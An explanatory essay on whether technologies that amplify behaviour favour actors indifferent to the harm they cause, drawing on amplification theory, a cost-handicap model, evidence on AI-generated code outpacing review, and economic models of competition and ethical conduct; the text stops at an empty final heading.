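# Do technologies that amplify behaviour favour actors who ignore the harm they cause to others?

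## What does it mean to say that a technology amplifies behaviour?

A technology amplifies behaviour when it lets people do more of what they already do, at lower cost or on a larger scale. With a petrol leaf blower, for example, a gardener who once raked a single lawn can clear several in the same afternoon and charge less for each. But the machine also multiplies the side effects of the work. Neighbours who never hired the gardener breathe the exhaust. According to the California Air Resources Board (CARB) fact sheet *SORE* (small off-road engines), using a commercial leaf blower for one hour produces about as much smog-forming pollution as driving a new car 1,100 miles, roughly the distance from Los Angeles to Denver.

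Some gardeners will pay extra for a cleaner leaf blower, and those who don't will charge slightly less. The same worry applies to powerful tools in general, from fishing nets to artificial intelligence. If care takes time and money, a tool that multiplies everyone's output may give an advantage to people who skip the care, and competition may then push the rest to skip it too. The reply is that careful people get the same tools, and that tools can also reduce the time and money that care takes. Judging between these views requires a more exact idea of amplification than the leaf blower example provides.

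### The amplification model

The idea took its modern form in arguments about the internet. Agre (2002), in *Real-Time Politics*, argued that people use a new technology for goals they already have. Institutions such as parties, legislatures, banks and families shape what people want and how they pursue it. When many people push in the same direction, their actions add up to a social force, which the technology strengthens. "The Internet changes nothing on its own", Agre wrote, though the forces it amplifies might change something. Many writers in the 1990s had asked what effect the internet would have on politics, as if it had a fixed tendency towards democracy or surveillance, and Agre thought the question was badly framed.

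A simple case is the finding that the heaviest users of online political information are mostly people who already cared about politics. Agre describes a more complicated case in elections. Cheap opinion research helps each campaign find the voters in the middle, which pushes contests towards a near tie. It also helps whichever party controls the drawing of electoral districts to sort voters into safe seats, and in elections to the US Congress this second effect far outweighed the first. Campaigns and parties were all using the research to pursue goals they already had, but the result depended on which of those goals it served best.

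In Agre's model, amplification is uneven, so a technology may strengthen one force a great deal and its rival hardly at all. Institutions are often settlements between opposed forces, and a settlement can break down when one of those forces grows. A technology that only amplifies existing behaviour can therefore still change society. For example, a town may tolerate a few careless operators for decades because they affect few people, but find the arrangement unworkable once they affect many. Agre therefore advised anyone predicting a technology's effects to survey the forces already at work before discussing the technology itself.

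Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who co-founded Microsoft's research laboratory in India, reached a similar view from fieldwork. He told GeekWire that, over more than fifty projects that used digital technology to help very poor communities, the intent and capacity of the partner organisations had mattered much more than the design of the technology. Toyama (2011) developed this view into a theory, building on Agre's work, in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*. He now calls the theory technology's "Law of Amplification".

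Toyama's main evidence comes from telecentres, a kind of internet café that governments, companies and charities set up in poor villages to speed development. One paper suggested that telecentres could double village incomes, and there were calls to put one in each of India's 640,000 villages. A few did well. One in south India reported saving a farmer more than a hundred dollars by arranging a video consultation that rescued an okra crop. But most telecentres could not cover their running costs, and many closed within months or years. Those that lasted nearly always had a devoted non-profit or a gifted entrepreneur behind them.

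The theory holds that technology multiplies what people can and want to do. Toyama rejects the additive view, in which a computer brings roughly the same benefit *b* to whoever receives it. In the multiplicative view, the outcome is *m* × *c*, where *c* is what a person would achieve unaided and *m* is the factor by which the tool multiplies it. If *c* is close to zero, the tool does almost nothing. If *c* is negative because the person's purpose is harmful, the tool makes matters worse. The same gun can therefore be used to keep the peace or to oppress people, depending on who holds it.

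Toyama also claims that technology widens the gap between rich and poor. Suppose that one person can raise $100 for charity in a day and another $10, and that a computer multiplies both figures by five. The gap grows from $90 to $450, but the ratio stays at ten to one. The stronger fundraiser pulls ahead in proportion only if the computer multiplies their total by more. Toyama argues that this often happens because the better-off have more access to the technology, more capacity to exploit it, and more motivation to use it for long-term gain. The same reasoning applies to harm, since a tool that multiplied careful and careless activity by the same factor would leave the ratio between them unchanged.

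Toyama concedes that the research on telecentres, though abundant, is limited in rigour and scale. A reply in Boston Review's *Affirmative Action Engineering* points out that most projects fail even in Silicon Valley, where capacity and motivation are plentiful, so a high failure rate in Indian villages proves less than it seems to. In the field interviews in *Amplification (Bridge)*, a member of a partner organisation recalled that only one or two farmers would take up composting after a slide show, whereas many did so after watching a video. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the choice of medium can change the size of the multiplier a good deal, and the law of amplification alone does not explain what determines that size.

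### The objection that tools are not neutral

The political theorist Langdon Winner had already attacked the habit of treating technologies as neutral instruments that people use well or badly. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) argued that a machine's design can settle a social question before anyone has decided how to use the machine. His most useful example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so buying one made sense only for a very large farm. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600, while output rose substantially. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs, though Winner knew of nobody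 who thought these changes were the result of a plot.

In Toyama's terms, the case can be described as unequal access, since the large growers could afford the amplifier and the small ones could not. That seems right but incomplete, because the harvester's price and bulk were features of the machine itself, and a small, cheap machine might have had a very different effect on who stayed in business. It would also be odd to say that the growers who gave up tomatoes were doing more of what they had always done. Winner thought some technologies leave even less room for choice. An atom bomb, for example, requires a strict chain of command whatever government owns it.

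A related objection concerns users' motives. Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, rejects the neutrality thesis, which he formulates roughly as the claim that an innovation can do harm on balance only if its users have condemnable preferences. Fishing shows why one might reject it. Industrial gear makes it easy to empty a large fishery, which is hard to do with traditional gear. A crew that holds back while others do not will lose income without saving the fish, so a fleet can empty the fishery even if nobody in it is wicked or unusually greedy.

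If Agre and Toyama are right, the same technology should have quite different effects among different users, and the way to forecast those effects is to study the users. If Winner is right, a given design should tilt outcomes in the same direction across many settings, and changing the design should change the outcome even when the users stay the same. Winner adds that people have the most choice over a technology when it is new, because investment and habit soon fix it in place. The two views are largely compatible, because the behaviour available to amplify depends on who the users are, while the design helps determine whose behaviour is amplified most.

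### Three kinds of actor

The leaf blower's exhaust is what economists call an externality. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, describes externalities as the effects that consumption, production and investment decisions have on people not directly involved in the transaction. An externality can be a benefit, but here the word means a cost unless the text says otherwise. Externalities persist because contracts and property rights do not cover every effect of people's actions. For example, people cannot sue a smoker for the damage from second-hand smoke (CORE Econ, *Air pollution*). People internalise an externality when they count the harm to others as a cost in their own decisions. They may do so because of conscience, a law, a bargain with the people affected, or the risk of losing customers.

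This gives three kinds of actor:

- A *careful actor* internalises all or much of the harm its activity causes.
- An *indifferent actor* does not seek the harm but gives it no weight.
- A *malicious actor* wants the harm, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

The labels describe conduct in a given activity and are a poor guide to character. A firm with cold-hearted owners, for example, counts as careful if a strict law makes it pay for every spill.

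The phrase "bad actor" causes confusion because it covers both indifferent and malicious actors. Winner's paper describes a clear case of malice in the sense used here. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines at his family's reaper works in Chicago, at an estimated cost of $500,000, to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union there. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and the company abandoned them after three years, but by then the union was gone. Harming those workers was the purpose of the purchase. By contrast, a tomato grower who bought a harvester wanted cheap tomatoes, and would have been no worse off if every displaced picker had found a better job the next day.

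An indifferent actor will switch to a harmless method as soon as it is cheaper, whereas a malicious actor may well pay extra for a method that does harm, as McCormick did.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, one can state the argument that amplification favours actors who ignore harm:

1. The technology amplifies an activity that harms third parties.
2. Care has a cost, and the technology does not lower that cost as fast as it lowers the cost of the activity itself.
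3. So indifferent actors gain ground on careful ones.
4. Competition makes the careful actors copy them or shrink.
5. Total harm rises.

The argument is about actors who are indifferent to the harm they cause. It isn't needed to explain how malicious actors benefit, because a better tool can help them do more damage even if they never take a customer from a competitor, and McCormick's machines were a commercial failure.

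The argument depends mostly on premise 2. If a new leaf blower were both cheaper and cleaner than the old one, a gardener who cared about the neighbours and one who did not would buy the same machine, and neither would gain an advantage over the other. The step to premise 3 also assumes that the two gardeners sell to the same customers and that those customers do not mind the exhaust. Premise 4 adds that careful firms drop their standards to keep their share of the market, which is different from keeping their standards and losing some of that share.

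Premise 5 does not follow from the other premises, because harm can rise or fall for two separate reasons. A *share effect* is a change in the proportion of activity carried out by indifferent rather than careful actors. A *scale effect* is a change in total harm because there is more activity, whoever carries it out. In a hypothetical industry, each unit of activity does 1 unit of harm when an indifferent actor performs it and 0.1 when a careful actor does.

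| Case | Careful activity | Indifferent activity | Indifferent share | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 80 | 20 | 20% | 28 |
| Both double | 160 | 40 | 20% | 56 |
| Same total, indifferent actors gain | 50 | 50 | 50% | 55 |
| Fivefold growth, careful actors gain | 450 | 50 | 10% | 95 |

In the second row, harm doubles although no actor gains on any other. In the third, it nearly doubles without any growth. The last row is awkward for both sides of the debate, because careful actors gain a larger share of the industry but total harm still more than triples. Showing that careful actors keep pace with a new technology answers premise 3 but not premise 5.

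A fall in harm per unit can limit the scale effect. CARB reports that small engines in California are now 40 to 80 per cent cleaner than before its regulations. If an engine emits 40 per cent less per hour, total pollution rises only if hours of use grow by more than two thirds; if it emits 80 per cent less, use would have to grow to more than five times its old level.

The best-known broad version of the argument comes from Daniel Schmachtenberger, a writer and speaker on the future of civilisation. Civilization Emerging's *New Economics Series 4* argues that "win-lose game theory, multiplied by exponential technology, is existential", meaning it threatens humanity's survival. Competition selects whatever gives an advantage here and now, including methods that push the harm elsewhere, and technology keeps making those methods more powerful. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*,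 Schmachtenberger illustrates this with polluted water. One producer raises its margins by no longer treating its waste. Others see it getting ahead and do the same, until the fish are dead and everyone is worse off. Societies could recover from such episodes in the past, but they might not now that there are far more people and each has far more power.

The water example contains premises 3 and 4 almost word for word, and the talk of exponential technology is a strong form of premise 1. Schmachtenberger relies largely on scale for premise 5, and appeals to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. For example, if energy use becomes 20 per cent more efficient, new uses become profitable and the total goes up. Rutt objected that a government could price the harm, for instance with a carbon tax that starts at $50 a ton and rises to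 $200. Schmachtenberger answered that countries that refused the tax would get ahead of those that adopted it, so the competition between firms would reappear as competition between states.

Premise 2 gets much less support. The example shows that treating waste costs money, but the premise also says that new technology makes production cheap while leaving treatment expensive, and no argument is given for that. Schmachtenberger does argue for a similar claim, that human power to exploit an environment grows faster than the environment's power to withstand it. He illustrates this with a lion that becomes a thousand times faster overnight, eats all the gazelles and then starves. But this compares the hunter's strength with the prey's defences, and doesn't show whether restraint becomes easier or harder for the hunter.

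## Why would a tool open to everyone help the indifferent actor more?

A new tool can favour indifferent actors even if careful rivals buy it on the same day at the same price. An indifferent actor counts only the cost of production, so a tool that makes production ten times cheaper removes nine tenths of its costs. A careful actor also counts the harm to other people. If the tool doesn't reduce that harm, it removes a smaller share of the careful actor's total, and the gap between the two widens. A textbook calculation shows the size of the effect, using illustrative numbers rather than data from a real industry.

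### The careful actor's handicap

Suppose that making one unit of a product costs the producer *c* and does *h* worth of harm to other people. The weight *w* is the fraction of that harm the producer counts as its own cost, which is 0 for an indifferent actor and 1 for a careful one. Values in between also make sense. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) suggested that a real person might be neither a pure egoist nor a pure utilitarian, and that another's happiness then "counts for a fraction".

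The producer therefore decides as if each unit cost *c* + *wh*. Now give every producer a tool that divides the private cost by *A* and the harm per unit by *B*. The careful actor's perceived cost falls to *c*/*A* + *wh*/*B*, and the indifferent actor's falls to *c*/*A*. Dividing the careful actor's figure by the indifferent actor's gives the careful actor's handicap:

handicap = 1 + *whA* / (*Bc*)

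In this formula, the tool affects the handicap only through the ratio *A*/*B*. A very powerful tool leaves the handicap unchanged if it reduces harm as fast as it reduces cost, while a modest tool that reduces only the cost increases it. Premise 2, that the cost of care falls more slowly than the cost of the activity, means that *A* is larger than *B*.

Premise 3 is about who gains ground, so it also needs an assumption about customers. *The Impact of Trade on Intra-Industry Reallocations and Aggregate Industry Productivity* (Melitz, 2003) sets out a standard model in which firms sell similar but not identical goods and set prices by adding the same percentage to their costs. The ratio of two firms' outputs then equals the ratio of their productivities raised to a power σ, which measures how readily customers switch between goods. With σ = 2, output is inversely proportional to the square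 of cost, so a firm that halves its cost sells four times as much. Firms in the model differ in productivity, not in how much they care about harm, so using the formula here means assuming that a careful firm sets its prices as if it had to pay for the harm.

Let *c* = 10, *h* = 2 and *w* = 1 for the careful actor. Before the tool, the careful actor perceives a cost of 12 and the indifferent actor a cost of 10, and the indifferent actor makes 1.44 times as much as the careful one. The table shows the effects of three tools. Its last two columns compare each actor with its own position before the tool.

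| Tool | Perceived cost, careful | Perceived cost, indifferent | Indifferent output ÷ careful output | Growth in careful output | Growth in harm from the indifferent actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 1.44 | – | – |
| *A* = 10, *B* = 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 16-fold | 100-fold |
| *A* = 10, *B* = 10 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.44 | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| *A* = 10, *B* = 20 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.21 | 119-fold | 5-fold |

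When the tool cuts only the private cost, the indifferent actor's lead grows from 1.44 to 9 because the harm rises from a sixth to two thirds of the careful actor's perceived cost. The careful actor's output still grows 16-fold, so a manager there who didn't look at competitors would think the business was doing very well.

If *A* and *B* are both 10, neither actor gains on the other. Both make a hundred times as much as before, with a tenth of the harm per unit, so each does ten times as much harm in total. As with the fishing fleets that Morrow describes, this happens without anyone's motives getting worse. In general, when σ is 2, the indifferent actor's total harm grows by a factor of *A*²/*B*. If a tool cuts production costs tenfold, a tenfold cut in harm per unit is enough to keep the careful actor's share steady, but it takes a hundredfold cut to keep the indifferent actor's total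 harm steady.

The result is sensitive to σ. If customers switch very readily (σ = 5), the first tool raises the indifferent actor's lead from about 2.5 to 243. If they are more attached to particular products (σ = 1.5), the lead rises from about 1.3 to 5.2. Careful firms are therefore safest in markets where their goods are hard to replace.

So far the careful actor has made fewer units, because each one seems more expensive to it, but not cleaner ones. Often a firm can instead remove the harm, for example by treating its waste, and a careful firm will do so whenever treatment costs less than *h*. The formula still works if *h* stands for the price of treatment and *B* for the factor by which the tool makes treatment cheaper. But total harm now depends on which firm makes each unit, because a customer who moves from the careful firm to the indifferent one replaces a clean unit with a dirty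 one.

Climate damage worth a fifth of production cost would also be large for most firms. Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer (2025), in *What might disclosure rules reveal about corporate carbon damages?*, estimated that the direct greenhouse gas emissions of roughly 15,000 listed companies caused damage averaging 3.1 per cent of revenue, at $190 per ton. The emissions figures are mostly estimates too, because most companies don't report them.

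If *h* were 3 per cent of *c*, the tool with *A* = 10 and *B* = 1 would raise the indifferent actor's lead only from 1.06 to 1.69. Production would have to become about 67 times cheaper for the careful actor's perceived cost to reach three times its rival's. But the average combines very different industries. Utilities, materials, energy and transport account for 89 per cent of the damage, so the argument is much stronger there than in most other industries. These figures also leave out other kinds of harm that firms do.

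### When making speeds up and checking does not

The same arithmetic applies to time. Suppose a worker spends 8 hours making an item and 2 hours checking it for faults that would hurt the people who use it, while an indifferent colleague skips the check. The careful worker needs 10 hours per item and the colleague 8, so the careful worker takes 1.25 times as long. A new tool then makes production ten times faster but does not speed up checking. The careful worker now needs 2.8 hours and the colleague 0.8, so the careful worker takes 3.5 times as long.

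In a 40-hour week the careful worker used to finish four items and the colleague five. With the tool they finish about 14 and 50. The careful worker used to look a little slow and now looks less than a third as productive, although checking an item takes as long as before. Even if making an item took no time, checking would limit the careful worker to 20 a week. If the tool also made checking ten times faster, the colleague would again finish 1.25 times as many items as the careful worker.

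Something like this happened recently at a software firm studied by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reads before the firm adopts them. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had risen only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent.

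The firm also automated much of its checking, so this may not be a case of *A* outpacing *B*. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19 per cent to about 84 per cent. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, though reversals are a crude measure because they miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. Still, the case is evidence against assuming that checking will always take two hours.

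Other evidence from programming is less encouraging. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reproduces telemetry from the vendor Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, but review time rose by 91 per cent and bug counts by 9 per cent. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that AI review removes the strain of the extra volume. Its interviews suggest that teams may turn to AI review because they already have more than they can read, which is a possible reason for caution about cause and effect.

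The model gives one general reason to expect *A* to outpace *B*. The indifferent actor's cost is *c*/*A*, which does not depend on *B*. An indifferent buyer will therefore pay for a tool that makes production cheaper but nothing extra for one that makes it cleaner, so an inventor who works only on cleanliness can sell only to careful buyers. This reason does not apply when one improvement makes production both cheaper and cleaner, as when an engine that burns less fuel also emits less.

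*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives another reason, specific to AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) In its model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result depends on an expert's wage, the expert's experience, and how long it takes to find out whether the result was right. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether backing a new company was a mistake. Extra computing power does little to shorten that wait, though an experienced judge may not need to wait as long. Automation can also remove the junior work through which people gain the experience needed to check results.

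Catalini and colleagues warn that when AI is used to check AI, similar systems tend to make the same mistakes, but they think better monitoring tools could lower the cost of verification. Their argument rests on a model, not measurements, and is most convincing for tasks whose faults take a long time to appear. It gives no reason to think that a filter for a leaf blower must stay expensive.

No one seems to know how often inventors make it easier to avoid harming others. One commenter on *Most externalities are solved with technology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought it would be just as easy to list problems that norms and laws had solved. The person who replied knew of no systematic analysis. Premise 2 is therefore best checked separately for each technology.

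### Growth from reinvested profits

A cost advantage can also compound. Suppose that a careful and an indifferent firm start at the same size and reinvest their profits. The indifferent firm spends nothing on care and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the careful firm grows by 20 per cent. After ten years the indifferent firm is nearly 14 times its original size and the careful firm about 6 times, so the indifferent firm has 69 per cent of their combined business.

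If a new technology doubles both growth rates, to 60 and 40 per cent, the indifferent firm's share after ten years is 79 per cent. Reaching that share at the old rates would have taken nearly seventeen years. The careful firm has grown to 29 times its original size, but it has lost more of its share than it would have at the old rates. Unlike a one-off doubling of both firms' output, doubling their growth rates speeds up the shift in shares, even though it treats the two firms alike.

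If the careful firm grows by 20 per cent a year and its rival by 30, care uses up a third of the careful firm's profits. Carbon damage gives some idea of how realistic that is. Greenstone and colleagues put the average damage at 44 per cent of operating profit, but a few heavy polluters pull that figure up, and Chicago Booth gives a median closer to 4 per cent. Suppose a firm paid for all its damage out of profits that would otherwise have let it grow by 30 per cent a year. With average damage, it would grow by about 17 per cent, and an indifferent rival would have 74 per cent of their combined business after ten years. With median damage, it would still grow by about 29 per cent, and the rival would have 52 per cent. This kind of selection would therefore be hard to notice for a typical firm.

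Economists who study how industries evolve have a general form of the reinvestment story, called replicator dynamics. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, write it as

change in market share = *f*(firm's productivity − industry average) × current share

where *f* is some function that rises with the difference. Firms that are more productive than average gain share, and the rest lose it. Skipping care raises measured productivity, because the firm produces the same goods with fewer hours or less equipment.

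But when Dosi and colleagues studied about 36,000 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, they found only a weak link between productivity and growth in all four countries. The link was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms. An earlier study they discuss, of French and Italian manufacturers, found that relative productivity explained only about 3 to 5 per cent of the variation in growth rates.

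The most productive firms may not want to expand fastest. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, used Canadian tax records and found that growth in firms' fixed assets rose with labour productivity up to a point and then fell. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe add that a characteristic associated with faster growth can still fail to spread, because firms compete on many characteristics at once. For example, a firm that saves money by dumping its waste may also be badly run or sell a product that few people want.

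None of these studies measured care directly, so they don't rule out an advantage from indifference. But they suggest that the ten-year figures above exaggerate how fast a cost advantage turns into market share. Dosi and colleagues also found that productivity in an industry rose more because firms improved their own methods than because better firms took business from worse ones. If care works the same way, an industry's standards are more likely to fall because existing firms become less careful than because indifferent firms outgrow careful ones. That would make premise 4, in which careful firms copy their indifferent rivals, more important than premise 3.

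### Assumptions that can fail

The calculation assumes that all the harm falls on other people. Often some of it falls on the person who caused it, as when programmers have to fix faults in their own unchecked code. If half of the harm in the first example fell on the producer, even an indifferent actor would count that half. After a tool with *A* = 10 and *B* = 1, the perceived costs would be 3 for the careful actor and 2 for the indifferent one, who would make 2.25 times as much as the careful actor instead of 9 times. The careful actor's perceived cost could never exceed twice the indifferent actor's, however far the cost of production fell.

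This protection weakens as more actors share the damage. A crew that fishes a lake alone suffers all the harm from emptying it. If a hundred crews fish there, each suffers about a hundredth, and a careful crew's handicap is almost as large as if all the harm it avoids causing would have fallen on others.

The calculation also leaves out customers and the law. Customers who pay extra for careful work raise the careful actor's income, and a tax or a court that makes the indifferent actor pay for the full harm removes the careful actor's disadvantage.

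Finally, the large increases in output assume that people buy far more when prices fall. Demand for some things, such as lawn clearing, hardly grows because a town has only so many lawns. If the total number of units in the first example stayed fixed, the tool with *A* = 10 and *B* = 1 would reduce the careful actor's share from 41 to 10 per cent, and its output would fall by about three quarters instead of growing. Real markets often lie between these cases. If customers kept their total spending constant, for example, the careful actor's output would grow about 2.2-fold instead of 16-fold.

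Fixed demand makes competition harder on the careful actor, but it can be much better for everyone else. With *A* and *B* both at 10, neither actor would gain on the other, and total harm would fall to a tenth of its old level instead of rising tenfold.

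## Does competition between firms wear down care?

Economists disagree about premise 4, that competition makes careful firms copy their indifferent rivals or shrink. In one account, competition could spread misconduct through a whole industry. In a more recent model, the amount of competition does not affect how careful a firm is, provided certain conditions hold.

### How misconduct can spread

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argued that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has caused. Suppose one shoe factory hires children because they cost less than adults, even allowing for their lower productivity. It can then cut its prices, and rival factories must hire children too or go out of business. In a less extreme case, the rivals survive but earn less. Shleifer assumes that ethical conduct is a normal good for factory owners, meaning that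 they choose more of it as their income rises. When competition lowers their income, they behave less ethically, even though their values haven't changed.

This reasoning helps predict which kinds of misconduct will spread. A bribe that lets an importer avoid a tariff lowers the importer's costs, so competing importers are under pressure to pay one too. Neither the importer nor the official has any reason to report it. A bribe for a permit that a firm was already entitled to raises the firm's costs, so paying it gives the firm no advantage over honest rivals. Such bribery is also common, but Shleifer explains it by competition among officials. Where senior officials sell government posts, the people who will collect the most bribes can afford to pay the most.

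Some economists expect markets to solve such problems, because customers will eventually avoid firms that behave badly. Shleifer found this "not compelling". Most people want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them, and a subcontractor that refuses to hire children may not survive until public opinion changes. Persuasion works better on firms with profits to spare. Protesters can influence Nike, for example, because its brand earns it more than it needs to stay in business.

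Shleifer nevertheless concluded that competition probably promotes ethical conduct in the long run, because it drives innovation and growth. Richer societies pay more for ethical conduct, both privately and through government enforcement, and their views about what is ethical tend to become less tribal. This argument concerns whole societies over long periods, so it offers little help to a careful firm that is losing customers this year. It also leaves out the scale effect, since a richer society may take more care over each unit but produce many more units.

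### "If I do not do it, someone else will"

Managers who lower standards under competition often defend the decision with the replacement argument, that someone else would have done the same anyway. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, give as examples doctors who overprescribe opioids and firms that sell weapons to dictators. They find that the argument has three premises: the supplier cares about the harm but would lose customers by acting on that concern, the supplier cares more about consequences than about personally avoiding wrongdoing, and the buyers gain from the supplier's bad conduct.

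The strength of this excuse depends on how much of the abandoned business rivals would pick up. If a factory stops making 100 dirty units and equally dirty rivals make 80 more, its refusal prevents the harm from only 20 units. But the excuse applies only to giving up sales. A factory that keeps selling the same 100 units and treats its waste prevents all the harm those units would have done, because it leaves no sales for rivals to pick up. For most decisions about care, then, the problem is whether a firm can pay for care and still keep its customers.

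The replacement argument does affect behaviour. Dewatripont and Tirole describe an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which a participant could save a mouse's life by giving up €10. In another version, the mouse would survive only if all eight participants in a group gave up the money, and many more people kept it. Each could reason that the mouse would probably die anyway, and that reasoning made its death more likely.

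### A model in which competition makes no difference

Dewatripont and Tirole study firms that choose both a price and a level of care, *a*. They show that, under three assumptions, each firm picks the level of care at which

*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *W*(*a*) is the effect that each unit sold has on other people's welfare, and *W*′(*a*) is the gain to them from a little more care.
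- *α* is the weight the firm gives to that gain compared with its own profit. It does the same job as *w* in the handicap formula, and is zero for an indifferent firm.
- *c*(*a*) is the cost of making one unit, and *c*′(*a*) is the extra cost of a little more care.
- *φ*(*a*) is what the care costs the customer, expressed in money. Its slope *φ*′(*a*) is positive if customers dislike care, as when a driver wants a polluting car to pass its inspection. It is negative if they will pay extra for care, and zero if they don't mind.

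A firm therefore keeps adding care until the benefit it counts no longer exceeds the extra cost plus the loss to its customers. The formula includes neither the number of rivals nor how easily customers can switch between them. Dewatripont and Tirole call this the irrelevance result.

Customers respond to the net price, which is the price they pay plus *φ*(*a*). Suppose the firm takes slightly more care and adjusts its price to keep the net price the same. It sells the same number of units, *D*, and its payoff changes by *D* × (*αW*′ − *c*′ − *φ*′) for each small increase in care. Competition affects *D*, but *D* multiplies the whole bracket, so competition cannot change whether the extra care raises the payoff. The firm can therefore choose its level of care first and then decide how hard to compete on price.

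A firm in a very competitive market loses more customers when it does something they dislike, but each lost customer is also worth less. Suppose a firm with 1,000 customers is considering a safeguard that costs nothing to install but annoys each customer as much as a 10-cent price rise. If competition is mild, the firm might lose 5 customers, each of whom would have earned it €20 at the price that maximises its profit, so the safeguard costs it €100. If competition is fierce, it might lose 50 customers, but competition would have cut its profit to €2 from each, so the safeguard again costs €100. The firm will therefore adopt the safeguard in both markets if it values the harm prevented at 15 cents per customer, or €150 in total, and in neither if it values it at 5 cents.

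The result holds only if the firm's concern is proportional to its output, so that harm from 2,000 units matters twice as much to it as harm from 1,000. Some owners may instead get the same satisfaction from not cutting corners whatever the firm's size. As such a firm grows, the profit from cutting corners grows but that satisfaction doesn't, so the firm takes less care.

Prices must also be flexible, so that the firm can charge customers more for care they like and less for care they dislike. Finally, the cost of extra care must be proportional to output (constant returns). Treating waste at a constant price per ton fits this assumption, but a single safety study for a whole product line does not. A large firm can spread the cost of the study over more units, and the general version of the formula implies that it will take more care than a small firm with the same values. If competition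 divides the market among more and smaller firms, each may take less of this kind of care.

The result concerns only whether firms change their standards, so a careful firm may still lose market share. An indifferent firm still takes no more care than its customers, workers and investors will pay for. As Ponthière and Stevens (2024) point out in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, showing that competition leaves the level of care unchanged does not show that the level is good.

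### Fixed prices and firms that run out of profit

The two effects no longer cancel out when prices are fixed. Suppose a regulator sets the price in the example so that the firm earns €20 per customer however many rivals it has. In a highly competitive market, the safeguard still drives away 50 customers, but it now costs the firm €1,000 instead of €100. The firm that valued the harm prevented at €150 will no longer adopt it. Dewatripont and Tirole show that, with fixed prices, more competition reduces care if customers dislike it and increases care if they value it. Their examples of fixed prices include taxis, notaries and doctors in some health systems, and some app stores and franchises where a private company sets the price.

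The result can also fail when firms differ greatly in how much they care. Dewatripont and Tirole imagine a selfish firm competing with a saintly one for customers who dislike care. The saintly firm would like to cut prices, because every customer it wins is one fewer for the selfish firm to serve carelessly. But it would lose money on each sale, and unless wealthy supporters cover the loss, it has to reduce its care until it breaks even. As competition becomes very intense, every firm's care falls towards the level chosen by the least careful profit-making firm. A single profit-making firm entering a market of non-profits is enough to cause this.

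Ponthière and Stevens find a similar result when customers value care. In their numerical example, an indifferent firm chooses a care level of 1 because that is what customers will pay for, while a careful rival with comfortable profits chooses 1.75. Although the careful firm's values stay the same, its care level falls as competition reduces its profits, first to 1.57, then to 1.34, and finally to 1.11, close to the indifferent firm's level.

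Premise 4 therefore holds in these models when care depends on an owner's conscience and the owner can no longer afford it. Care survives when other people pay for it, whether customers through higher prices, workers through lower wages or investors through lower returns. American hospitals provide some evidence of this pressure. Dewatripont and Tirole cite research by Arnould and colleagues, who found that non-profit hospitals facing more competition from for-profit ones gave more weight to financial results when setting managers' pay and replacing managers. This finding doesn't show that patients received worse care.

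### When customers cannot tell firms apart

The irrelevance result also assumes that customers can see what each firm does. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, instead assume that customers see only the industry's average conduct, which seems realistic for many kinds of harm. A shopper may have heard that some clothing factories abroad are unsafe without knowing which brands use them, and may dismiss any brand's claim to be different as advertising.

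If there are *n* firms, a firm that improves its own conduct raises the average by only 1/*n* as much. Customers therefore reward it for only that fraction of the improvement, although it pays the whole cost. The formula becomes

*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*ᴹ)/*n*

where *a*ᴹ is the industry's average level of care. If customers value care, more rivals now mean less of it. In one of Baland and Ferroni's examples, if the firm's concern and the customers' willingness to pay both have a value of 1, a monopolist chooses a care level of 1.41. Each of two competing firms chooses 1.00, and each of ten chooses 0.69. With a very large number of firms the level approaches 0.62, which is the care that the owner's conscience supports without any help from customers.

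If customers dislike care, the effect reverses, and more rivals lead each firm to take more care, because a firm that cuts corners to please its customers gets only a small part of the credit. If customers do not mind, the number of rivals again makes no difference. Eco-labels and fair-trade labels can reduce the problem by showing which firm did what.

Even well-informed customers may not act on their values when they shop. Ponthière and Stevens mention a German study in which some people who were concerned about farm animals were unwilling to pay more for better treatment. They represent this by multiplying *φ*′ by a factor *β* below 1. When customers value care, this factor lowers the amount of care firms provide, but the amount still does not depend on how many rivals a firm has.

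### What a tool that cheapens only output would do

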